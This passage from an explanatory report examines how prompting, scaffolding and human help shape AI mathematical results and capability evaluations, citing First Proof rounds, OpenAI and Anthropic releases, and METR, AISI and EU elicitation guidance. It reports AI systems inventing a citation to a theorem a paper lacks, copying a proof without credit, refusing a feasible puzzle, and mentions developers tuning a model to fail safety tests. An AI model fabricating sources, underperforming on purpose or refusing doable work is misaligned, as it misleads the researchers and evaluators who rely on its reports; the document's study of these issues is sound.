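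The prompts themselves would be better evidence than this argument from scale, but Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published them for only ten of the proofs. Those ten also come with a summary of what the model tried. For the rest, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's description of its procedure. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, objected that this description was far too vague, because it did not explain whether the model wrote each proof in one go or revised it repeatedly with feedback from a proof checker. If the model had such feedback, "a single prompt" would accurately describe the human input but would be misleading about the system, because the proof checker would also have guided the model.

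One of the most important results is the least suitable as an example of minimal prompting. The model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Before this, mathematicians could not rule out zeros in any vertical strip of the region where they might lie. Leech and colleagues point out that, according to OpenAI, this result did not come from the standard procedure. They infer that it needed far more than three hours of computing, but it could also have involved more prompting.

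### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

A second case from October 2026 concerns 3-SAT, a basic problem in computer science. The input is a list of conditions on n variables, each of which can be true or false. Each condition specifies values for three variables and is satisfied if at least one of them has its specified value. The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies all the conditions. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods existed, but all took exponential time, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that this is unavoidable.

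Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the exponential time hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential function of the number of variables. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input. OpenAI's models also refuted the hypothesis, in work that the company released on October 26 with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

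Claude found its algorithm ten days before OpenAI published, so it cannot have taken the idea from OpenAI's paper. Two companies' models also refuted the same hypothesis so close together that it is less likely either success depended on one unusually clever prompt. This is stronger evidence in the models' favour than either company's description of its own procedure.

"No human input" cannot be literally true of the whole project, because somebody or something had to start the model on 3-SAT. The wording of that request could also matter, because most computer scientists believed the hypothesis. Asking for a faster algorithm would have pointed the model away from the common view and towards the answer, while asking it to prove or disprove the hypothesis would not. But even a request for a faster algorithm would have contained none of the algorithm itself, so the central idea would have been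 the model's in either case.

Human involvement took a different form in another of Anthropic's 2026 projects, where people repeated their demands during the work. In July, the company reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in cryptographic systems, at a cost of $100,000 in tokens. Willison (2026) quotes a prompt from that project that begins "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The sentence contains no cryptography, but the word "again" suggests that a person had judged earlier findings too easy, a judgment that the model had apparently failed to make.

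### Choosing problems and recognising answers

None of the October results test whether a model can choose a worthwhile problem. Human mathematicians had already stated the 4,000 open problems precisely and thought them worth solving. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was also an obvious target, because many other results depended on it. There is little evidence about the questions models come up with themselves. In *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, Moskowitz quotes the mathematician Nikhil Srivastava on a colleague who generated 100 questions with AI over a few months, one of which was "really good". This is a single anecdote, and a person had to pick out the good question.

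Selecting the right answers is much easier in mathematics than in most fields, because a program can check a formal proof. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean. For these, the company could have discarded thousands of failed attempts automatically. A person still has to check that the formal statement is the one mathematicians had in mind, but this is often quick. The statement about the zeta function, for example, is nine lines long and uses a standard definition from Lean's mathematical library.

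The remaining results required some other form of judgment. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs soon after the release and repaired 14 others, so whatever selection it used missed some errors. The errors affected a small share of the papers, and readers found them quickly because they could check the mathematical arguments line by line.

A hypothesis in biology cannot be checked in this way. The co-scientist's five hypotheses all made sense, and the researchers knew the first was right only because they had already done the experiments. If a model produced 4,000 biological hypotheses and 5.9% were correct, a laboratory would have to find the 234 correct ones by experiment, which could take years. Marcus similarly writes that OpenAI's system might be a step towards general intelligence or might only exploit a field where programs can verify the answers. The October release is not enough to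 tell which is true, because it contains only mathematics and closely related subjects.

### First Proof's open round

First Proof, a project started by research mathematicians, addresses several of these weaknesses by controlling the test. Its first round, in February 2026, used ten lemmas (smaller statements proved on the way to a larger one) from work that its organisers had not yet released. Each had a human proof of at most five pages that had never appeared online, so no model could have learned it in training. *First Proof* (2026) describes the task as the last and best-specified stage of mathematical research, when the question and the framework are already clear, and states that the ten questions should not yet be considered a benchmark.

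Anyone could spend a week trying to prove the ten lemmas, with as much human help as they liked. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported a large gap between the results of companies and the public. In the organisers' own tests, the best public models had proved two of the lemmas. Amateurs and professional mathematicians then built scaffolds around public models, and together they added only one more. OpenAI's internal model appeared to prove five, and Google DeepMind's Aletheia appeared to prove six, though experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's proofs.

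Better models, better scaffolds or human help could each explain this gap. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* is unusually open about the human help. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts, and they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts had commented on them. They also passed drafts back and forth between the model and ChatGPT, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts themselves. OpenAI called the process less clean than it would have liked. Google said that Aletheia had worked with "absolutely no human intervention". The organisers could not verify either account.

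Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, one of the outside teams, report in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches* that they solved two of the problems with AI, subject to further checks, and that one prompt was never enough. They mostly gave the model one of two instructions. When it was stuck, they asked it to plan different approaches for several agents. When it presented a proof, often too early, they told it to audit the proof ruthlessly. They also had different models check each other's work.

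Neither instruction contains any mathematics, so a program could have issued both. But choosing between them took some judgment, and the team also intervened in other ways. At one point, the model found a recent write-up that claimed to prove a theorem very close to the one it needed. The team suspected that the write-up came from a competitor and told the model not to use references from 2026. A fully automatic run might have built its proof on that source.

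### One prompt against three scaffolds

The organisers designed the second round to remove this uncertainty about human help. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the rules:

1. Each system had to use models that were available to the public, and the organisers could publish its code and logs.
2. The organisers ran every system themselves, on their own cloud servers.
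3. A system received ten problems, had 24 hours and could get no further input from anyone.
4. At least two expert referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it.
5. The editors then rated the solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions or rejected.

The first two ratings counted as a pass. The problems came from many fields of mathematics, and each had an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. Before the organisers chose the final ten, they let the problems' authors test them on several strong models with a 30-minute limit. None of those models solved any of the ten.

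Four systems took part. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received each problem with a short prompt written by an OpenAI researcher. The researcher asked for a complete and rigorous proof, with careful citations and clearly stated lemmas, and told the model to "work very hard" and not to return without a complete proof. The prompt therefore contained quality standards and a stopping rule, but no ideas for any of the problems. The other three were scaffolds built by university teams.

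| System | Main model | Passes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 6 of 10 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with one prompt | – | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

The UCLA scaffold passed the same five problems as its main model did with a single prompt, at 41 times the cost, so it showed no benefit under pass-or-fail grading. *From Solvers to Research*, the survey of AI in formal mathematics mentioned earlier, discloses as a conflict of interest that nine of its authors helped develop the scaffold or led the work.

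ProofCouncil probably improved on the plain model. It passed two problems that ChatGPT failed, and failed only one that ChatGPT passed, where it produced no answer because OpenAI's service returned errors. Abouzaid and colleagues think it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have solved that problem too. ProofCouncil's best solution, to a problem about random processes, was correct and new, and proved a stronger intermediate result than the human proof. ChatGPT's attempt at the same problem glossed over the central difficulty with an incorrect citation.

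The other extra pass is less clear-cut because the solution was incomplete. The problem was to find all the probabilities for which a certain inequality holds, and nobody knows the full answer. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for some new cases but missed what the human authors considered their main idea, a connection to a known conjecture. The referees still judged its mathematics correct and recommended minor revisions.

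ProofCouncil's lead of two problems is weak evidence because each system was run only once. Both systems attempted the same nine problems, and their pass/fail verdicts differed on only two. If the systems were equally good, both differences would favour ProofCouncil one time in four. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of scaffolding, because ProofCouncil consulted Claude and Gemini models as well as ChatGPT, and a solution could have come from the Claude or Gemini models' knowledge.

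The comparison lacks a baseline with an equal budget. For the price of the ProofCouncil run, the organisers could have given every problem to ChatGPT about 27 times. In the code evolution experiments, repeated sampling sometimes matched a complex search. But a program scored each answer in those experiments, whereas here someone would have had to find the correct proof among 27 attempts. Much of a good mathematical scaffold's value may come from automating that selection.

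Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as several models combined in a framework that outsiders cannot inspect. The test therefore compared a company's private scaffold plus a short prompt with three public scaffolds. The private scaffold may be part of the reason ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed five problems after the models in the preliminary tests had solved none. The longer time limit probably mattered less, because the system averaged only 39 minutes on the nine problems with a recorded time.

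### Information in the problem statements

Even a one-shot test can give the system information that a researcher might not have. Four of the ten problems were phrased as statements to prove, so a solver could be sure they were true, while the other six left the answer open. Knowing the answer can save a lot of effort, as with the hint about Nikodym sets. Momus wasted its attempts at two of those six problems trying to prove something false.

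This information did not appear to raise the scores. The systems passed on 5 of 15 attempts at the problems with a known conclusion and on 12 of 24 at the others. The two groups also differed in difficulty, so the lower pass rate in the first group is little evidence that the information lowered scores.

Similarity to published work seems to have mattered more. Abouzaid and colleagues observed that the systems did best when a problem resembled results in the literature. For example, Richard Schwartz posed a variant of a question he had answered in a recent paper about the shape of a Möbius band, a strip of paper joined with a half-twist. Three systems passed by adapting that paper's argument. Two of them didn't cite the paper, and one copied parts of it line by line, including the labels.

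This case resembles the co-scientist one, except that nobody gave the systems the crucial paper. They found it or knew it from training, recognised that it was relevant and adapted its proof to a different setting. Schwartz had estimated that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Most of the solution was already in the published literature, though none of it was in the prompt. Keeping the prompt minimal does not remove this kind of human contribution, and removing it would make little sense, since human researchers also depend on the literature.

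The instruction not to return without a complete proof may have encouraged ChatGPT to invent a theorem. On a geometry problem that no system solved, ChatGPT cited a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove, and attributed it to a paper that doesn't contain it. ProofCouncil made some real progress on the same problem and clearly stated that its solution was incomplete. Testing whether the instruction had this effect would require a second run without it.

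### A third round with stronger models

First Proof repeated the comparison in October 2026 with newer models and ten new problems with human solutions of up to twelve pages. Its press release, First Proof (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra answered seven problems correctly for $36 and ProofCouncil answered nine for $1,888, about 52 times as much. All the systems again had 24 hours and no human input.

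The scaffold thus led by two problems with a much stronger model at its core, which makes the second round's result look less like luck. However, First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five models in the new ProofCouncil, including GPT-6 Astra Pro and Claude Fable 5.1, so the models still differ along with the scaffold. Wrong answers also now earned negative points, to encourage systems to give no answer when they had no good one. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two rounds into one success rate because of this scoring change.

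The scaffold also improved the citations. Reviewers found them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. One would expect a scaffold to help with this, because people can specify how to check references before knowing anything about the problem.

A scaffold could not make up for a weak model. Humanize, a system that ran on the open-weight model Kimi K3, cost about $2,000, and all its submissions contained major errors. GPT-6 Astra did far better with a single prompt, at less than a fiftieth of the cost. The organisers did not test Kimi K3 with a single prompt, so the scaffold may have helped a little.

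Teams that rerun earlier rounds on their own have reported larger gains. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that its scaffold, Ansatz, passed ten out of ten problems from the second round, compared with four for a configuration called "Plain". These figures come from the paper's own comparison, not First Proof's test. The team had to disable web search during the runs because First Proof had published the solutions in June, but the scaffold's designers could already have known which problems earlier systems had failed and why.

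### Unreported failures and missing controls

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, and said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. Without that number, readers cannot calculate the system's success rate, which would be 50% if OpenAI had tried 20 problems but 0.5% if it had tried 2,000. The October release was a clear improvement because it included the total number of problems, though it did not list the attempts at each one.

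Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, summarise four of the mathematician Terence Tao's objections to how companies report AI results in mathematics: they announce successes but not failures, often leave out the costs, don't make clear how much human experts guided the work, and may present solutions that were partly in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that companies rarely compare different models on the same problems.

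The benchmark in *FrontierMath Erdős* is designed to avoid all of these weaknesses except the overlap with the literature. Bloom selected 68 of 652 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty. Five models attempted each problem once, in the same published scaffold, with no human guidance and a budget of $300 per attempt. A solution counted only if Lean accepted a proof or disproof. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two problems, and the other four models resolved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but that result does not count toward its score because the run cost $405.

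Astra scored 3% on Bloom's 68 problems, but seven out of ten in First Proof's third round. Both tests used little or no human guidance, so the difference probably comes mostly from the problems. Every First Proof problem has a human solution of a few pages, while nobody had solved Bloom's problems, which were chosen partly because they were hard. A collection of published successes could include work at either level of difficulty, and readers couldn't tell from it how much harder one level was than the other.

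Adamczewski and Bloom's design solves the problem of unreported failures, but it does not measure the effect of human advice, because no model received any. In the case reports, the systems did receive help. Penadés and colleagues gave the co-scientist their background material, and Lupsasca got the right answer after the warm-up, but a single run with help does not show how often the system would have succeeded without it. OpenAI could measure the effect of advice in its own release by repeating some of the 372 problems with only the problem statement, and some of the failures with a hint from an expert.

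Such controls are best run before the results are published. Once a solution is online, later models may learn it in training, and a success without the hint no longer shows that the model could have found the idea itself. Epoch AI had this problem when newer models had already learned the training method it was testing. A company that keeps the original model can repeat the experiment later with web access switched off. Outside researchers usually cannot, because many of these discoveries came from models that the companies have never released.

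## Evidence that minimal prompts understate ability

A poor prompt can lead evaluators to conclude that a model lacks an ability it has. This is the opposite of crediting a model with an expert's ideas, and in a safety evaluation it can be the worse mistake. Suppose a company asks a model in one sentence to break into a computer network, sees it fail and releases it, and a patient user then gets it to succeed. The damage is the same whether the ideas came from the user or the model, so a developer needs to know what a user could get from the model with effort.

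### What elicitation guidance asks for

METR (2024) published guidelines for this work. They give three reasons to test a model with improvements instead of exactly as it is. Someone may steal the model or modify it. Once a model is widely available, many users will try many different approaches. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the test tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability, which is harder to get away with if evaluators actively try to improve its performance. No evaluator can try every approach, so the guidelines aim to estimate what a moderate effort could achieve:

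1. The evaluator trains the model to follow instructions and use tools, and gives it the best available scaffold.
2. The evaluator runs it on practice tasks and improves the prompts, tools or training until the main causes of failure are gone or have resisted a serious attempt to fix them.
3. The evaluator runs it on separate test tasks and sorts the remaining failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment on the test tasks |
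|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model wrongly says that it can't use the internet | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Fix it as if it were spurious, or try to fix it on the practice tasks only |

The guidelines treat missing information in a similar way. If a model fails for lack of advice that would help on every task, the failure is spurious and the evaluator can add the advice to the prompt. A failure is real if the model needed a hint about one particular task, so the evaluator can't supply hints on the test tasks, even though the procedure is designed to find out how much a model can do. METR described these recommendations as informed guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation. It also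 acknowledged that the result will be too high if evaluators excuse real failures as spurious, and too low if they overlook failures that would be easy to fix.

In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks its researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, avoid leaks of test data, fix glaring failures and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help. The researchers report negative results as well as positive ones. AISI also notes that malicious users differ in their computing resources and in the expertise they can put into a prompt. A virologist's prompt fairly tests what a virologist could do with the model, but it would overstate the danger from a novice.

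The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI places a similar requirement on developers of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adapting scaffolds, tools, prompts and computing time. At a minimum, their elicitation must match the skill of the relevant misusers and the model's expected use. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It also requires enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. The code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

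This evidence is a good argument against relying on a minimal prompt in a safety evaluation, but a record of the prompt is still necessary. Anyone could repeat a dangerous result that required only general advice, but if it required a hint that only a few specialists could have written, only they could repeat it in the same way. The two results might have the same score but call for very different precautions.

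### Measured gains from elicitation

Early studies found large gains. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measured a technique's "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve performance as much as the technique does. Most of the techniques they examined had a gain above 5, and some above 20. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt helped more than a 26-fold increase in training compute on one set of language tests, though it helped less on others. Chain-of-thought prompting helped more than a 9-fold increase on many benchmarks.

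Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other papers rather than running experiments, and they had little confidence in any single estimate. Their sources included the papers that introduced the techniques, and researchers are less likely to publish a technique that failed. Many of the techniques also involved further training, so the overall result does not measure prompting alone.

In a preliminary study, METR (2024) compared the gains from a developer's training with those from an evaluator's scaffolding. With a simple scaffold, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions completed 5% of a varied set of tasks, and the version released in June 2023 completed 30%. METR's staff then added better tools, new prompts and a second model that chose among eight possible actions at each step. These raised the score to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant.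 Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than the simple one. Most of the improvement in this study came from OpenAI's training, but METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the earlier model, so the 25-point difference may overstate the effect of training.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether models do much better with newer commercial scaffolds than with the two general scaffolds METR normally uses. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model succeeds half the time. Of METR's usual scaffolds, ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again, while Triframe has extra model calls that give advice, propose several actions and rate them. Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI made for their own models, have far longer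 and more elaborate prompts, which include instructions to keep to-do lists on long tasks.

The commercial scaffolds were not clearly better. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result. But Claude Code and Codex are mostly for work with a person present, and GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was there. The general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, also had tools and feedback, so the comparison suggests that a longer prompt adds little to a good simple loop, but not that a model can do without a loop.

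Two other studies from 2026 found larger differences between scaffolds. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. On the harder questions, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold ranged from 6 percentage points for GPT-5.5 to 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.7 it was 14 points, or 28 after excluding runs affected by a software defect. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not show this.

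Noise may explain part of these gaps, because the highest of three noisy scores will usually exceed the lowest even if the scaffolds are equally good. ReAct also had different web tools from the other two scaffolds, which may account for some of the difference. Starace switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, and with it on, the stronger models might have depended less on the scaffold.

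Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used existing results from a public leaderboard that tests the same models in different scaffolds. In some cases, a scaffold designed for the benchmark matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the price. On GAIA, the same change of scaffold helped some models and hurt others. They advise evaluators to run several scaffolds and take the best result to find a model's maximum ability, but to use the scaffold used in practice to predict ordinary performance. Some specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks, as they note, so the best-scoring one needs a further test on new tasks.

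Published research may also understate current abilities because it often tests weaker models than the best available. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of 4,766 papers that evaluate language models, found that the median paper tested models 10.85 points behind the best available systems on an index of general capability, a figure that Starace quotes. Publication delays and limited access to new models contribute to this gap, so it is not a measure of bad prompting. But a reader who takes a failed test in a paper as evidence about the newest models could be misled by both the minimal prompt and the weaker model.

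### Prompts for models that already reason

Many older prompts told a model how to think, and newer models often think that way without instructions. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared a simple request for step-by-step reasoning with an elaborate set of rules on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The rules raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o by about 4 points but lowered GPT-5's from 96.36% to 94.00%, an increase of about two-thirds in errors. GPT-5 already scored close to the maximum with the simple prompt, so the rules had little room to help.

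The trend differs between developers. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) found that such techniques helped less with each generation of GPT models, but remained useful or became more useful with Alibaba's Qwen models. With newer Mistral models, worked examples still helped, while instructions to reason often made no difference or reduced performance. A fair test of one company's models may therefore require a technique that no longer helps another's.

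A smaller gain from prompting can also mean that the model already does what the prompt asks for. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* by comparing three conditions. They asked the model to reason step by step, asked for only the final answer, or wrote the beginning of the answer themselves and stopped the model after at most 16 tokens, so it had no room to reason in writing.

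Many models wrote out their reasoning even when told to give only the answer. The commercial model Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode switched off, gave long answers to 79% of a set of competition problems. Asking it to reason raised its accuracy by only 2.7 points over asking for the answer alone, but by 16.0 points over answers it gave with no room to reason. Written reasoning still helped this model, but the instruction to reason added little because the model usually reasoned anyway.

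The choice of baseline prompt also changed which models seemed to benefit most. When Ariel and colleagues switched from one baseline to the other, about one pair in five among 29 open-weight models changed order. The measured gain depends on how the baseline prompt p₀ is written, even if the better prompt stays the same. A reported three-point gain from prompting is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both prompts and the limits on the answer.

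The gap has thus narrowed for instructions on how to reason, at least for well-trained models like GPT-5, but there is no good evidence that it has narrowed for tools, memory and feedback. The adapted setup for ARC-AGI-3, which mainly improved the model's memory, raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points. An evaluator could therefore badly understate a research agent's ability by giving it a poor memory, even if removing elaborate instructions does little harm.

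### Comparisons with people

Minimal prompts can also make comparisons between models and people unfair. *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (Lampinen, 2022) examines one such case. Earlier researchers had tested whether people and language models could choose the right verb in sentences with nested clauses, such as "The dogs that the girl beside the trees feeds are hungry," where "are" has to agree with "dogs". People did better than the models on the hardest sentences, which seemed to show that the models could not process this structure as humans do.

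But the people had received instructions and practice, while the models had received only the start of each sentence. Lampinen gave a large model a short prompt with far less content than the human training. The model then outperformed the people and did well on more deeply nested sentences than the earlier researchers had tried with people. The prompt probably made clear what kind of text the model was supposed to continue, since it could hardly have taught the model English grammar.

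A test often requires skills other than the one it is meant to measure. For example, a researcher can test whether a model knows that a sentence is grammatical by asking it to judge the sentence, or by checking whether it assigns the sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical version. Asking also requires the model to understand a question about grammar. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), Hu and Frank found that models scored lower on the more demanding versions of several tests, and that the difference was greatest for smaller models and those with less training.

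A bare prompt can exaggerate the difference between a weak model and a strong one. This happened in the *Numberwang* experiment, where the formatting errors came mostly from smaller models. Research agents face similar demands when they must write a paper that meets formatting rules and a length limit. An evaluator who wants to measure the research can fix the formatting before grading, without changing the ideas.

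These findings support giving models the same instructions as people, but not unlimited instructions. ARC-AGI-3 treats both equally by leaving them to work out the rules. METR's guidelines consider a task faulty if people unknowingly relied on information that the agent did not have. Equal treatment is harder to arrange in research. A doctoral student may get months of advice from a supervisor, so a model that gets none faces a harder test. Giving the model the same advice would make the comparison fairer, but some of the ideas would then be the supervisor's in both cases, and the evaluator would have to record them.

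### Wording and scoring

Even trivial changes to a prompt can affect a model's score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues varied features such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between parts of a prompt. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model differed by 76 percentage points between formats that meant the same thing. An evaluation that uses a single minimal prompt could therefore badly underestimate a model because of the prompt's formatting.

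Later work suggests that some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that many evaluations use rigid answer matching, which rejects correct answers that are phrased unexpectedly. When they used a language model to judge the meaning of the answers instead, scores varied much less between prompts and the ranking of models became more stable. The low scores were still misleading, but better scoring would correct them without changing the prompt.

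Scoring is only part of the explanation, because wording also affects accuracy by changing what models do before they answer. Ariel and colleagues reworded the one sentence that asked for a final answer and found that this changed how often the models reasoned first. Among the models whose behaviour changed most, accuracy rose whenever they reasoned more often. When the models had no room to reason, average accuracy on school mathematics stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under six different requests.

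An evaluator can separate these causes by reading the outputs. If the answer is correct but in the wrong format, the scoring needs to be improved. If the model skipped its usual reasoning, the prompt needs to allow it. If neither explains the failure, the evaluator can try a few other neutral wordings to see how much the result depends on arbitrary details of the first prompt. None of these steps requires adding domain knowledge.

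### Telling a model that it can succeed

A model may also fail because it gives up or never seriously tries. Goedecke (2026), in *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, argues that this is now a major obstacle to AI discoveries. Models learned from text written before AI could solve hard research problems, so they often treat such problems as too hard for them. Goedecke advises insisting on the hard problem, refusing easier substitutes and reassuring the model that it is more capable than it thinks. One example is the cryptography project with Claude Mythos Preview, in which people repeatedly asked the model for a more important result.

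A simpler precedent for this argument comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Ten disks take 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves. DeepSeek's R1 declined to write them out on the grounds that this was impossible. But a language model can produce a thousand short lines of text, so the failure was poor evidence that R1 lacked knowledge of the method.

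Getting a model to attempt a task does not ensure that it succeeds. Goedecke also tested a small Qwen model whose tendency to refuse had been removed. It attempted the puzzle with eight disks, which takes 255 moves, but went wrong about halfway through. An evaluator who counted every refusal as a hidden success would have overestimated this model's ability.

Models can also be too optimistic. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's average estimate for these was 62%, but it settled only 9, or 10%. The estimates were still somewhat useful for choosing problems, since the model settled 4 of the 17 it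 gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70.

This result complicates Goedecke's argument but doesn't refute it. The request implied that 100 suitable problems existed, which may have encouraged optimism. The study also excluded every problem the model thought it was unlikely to solve. A model could overestimate its chances when asked for a forecast and still give up too early during the work. Khaitan and colleagues didn't compare encouraged and unencouraged runs, so their study can't show whether the model would have settled fewer conjectures with a neutral prompt.

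Whether encouragement in a prompt counts as help depends on what the prompt's writer knew. Anyone could tell a model to keep working until it has checked a complete proof, whatever the problem, so a score obtained with that instruction is still good evidence that the mathematical ideas came from the model. METR's guidelines classify giving up with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure, so an evaluator who follows them should correct that failure.

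If the prompt's writer has seen a solution, "This problem can be solved" gives the model real information. Like the Nikodym hint, it is something nobody could honestly say about an open problem. Using the same encouraging sentence for every open problem may still change how long the model works, but it cannot show which problems are within reach, because it doesn't reflect a person's judgment about any particular one.

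Repeated encouragement can include human judgment, because a person who reads a result, decides that it is too minor and tells the model to continue is acting as a verifier. To test whether that judgment matters, an evaluator could have a program send the same message at fixed intervals. If the results are equally good, the person's judgment probably added little. The test should also include false conjectures and count incorrect proofs, since pressure to succeed might lead a model to invent a missing step.

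### Prompting as a way to study models

Trying many prompts can reveal new behaviour as well as raise scores. Holtzman and Tan compare a language model to an unfamiliar organism whose behaviour researchers have to discover by experiment. They defend both systematic hypothesis tests and exploratory prompting, in which researchers try new prompts to look for new behaviour. A single minimal prompt is a poor way to explore because it shows the model's behaviour in only one situation.

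Researchers exploring an early version of GPT-4 found that it could write a small 3D game and hide messages in stories. Later researchers tested how far such abilities extended and found, for instance, that the model could decode a shift cipher, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, but had trouble encoding text with it. A single test would not have revealed this difference. Researchers can also repeat an experiment on the same model with one detail changed, which is much harder with a person who remembers the first attempt.

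Holtzman and Tan make a strong case that a model's best behaviour under a carefully chosen prompt is a legitimate object of study. But if prompting is an experiment, the prompt is part of the method, and other researchers need it to repeat the work. They also need to know how many prompts were tried before it and whether the final one was tested on fresh problems. A researcher who finds a prompt that makes a model prove a theorem has shown that the model can prove it with that prompt. If the prompt named the central lemma, the next experiment is to remove the mention of the lemma and run the model again.
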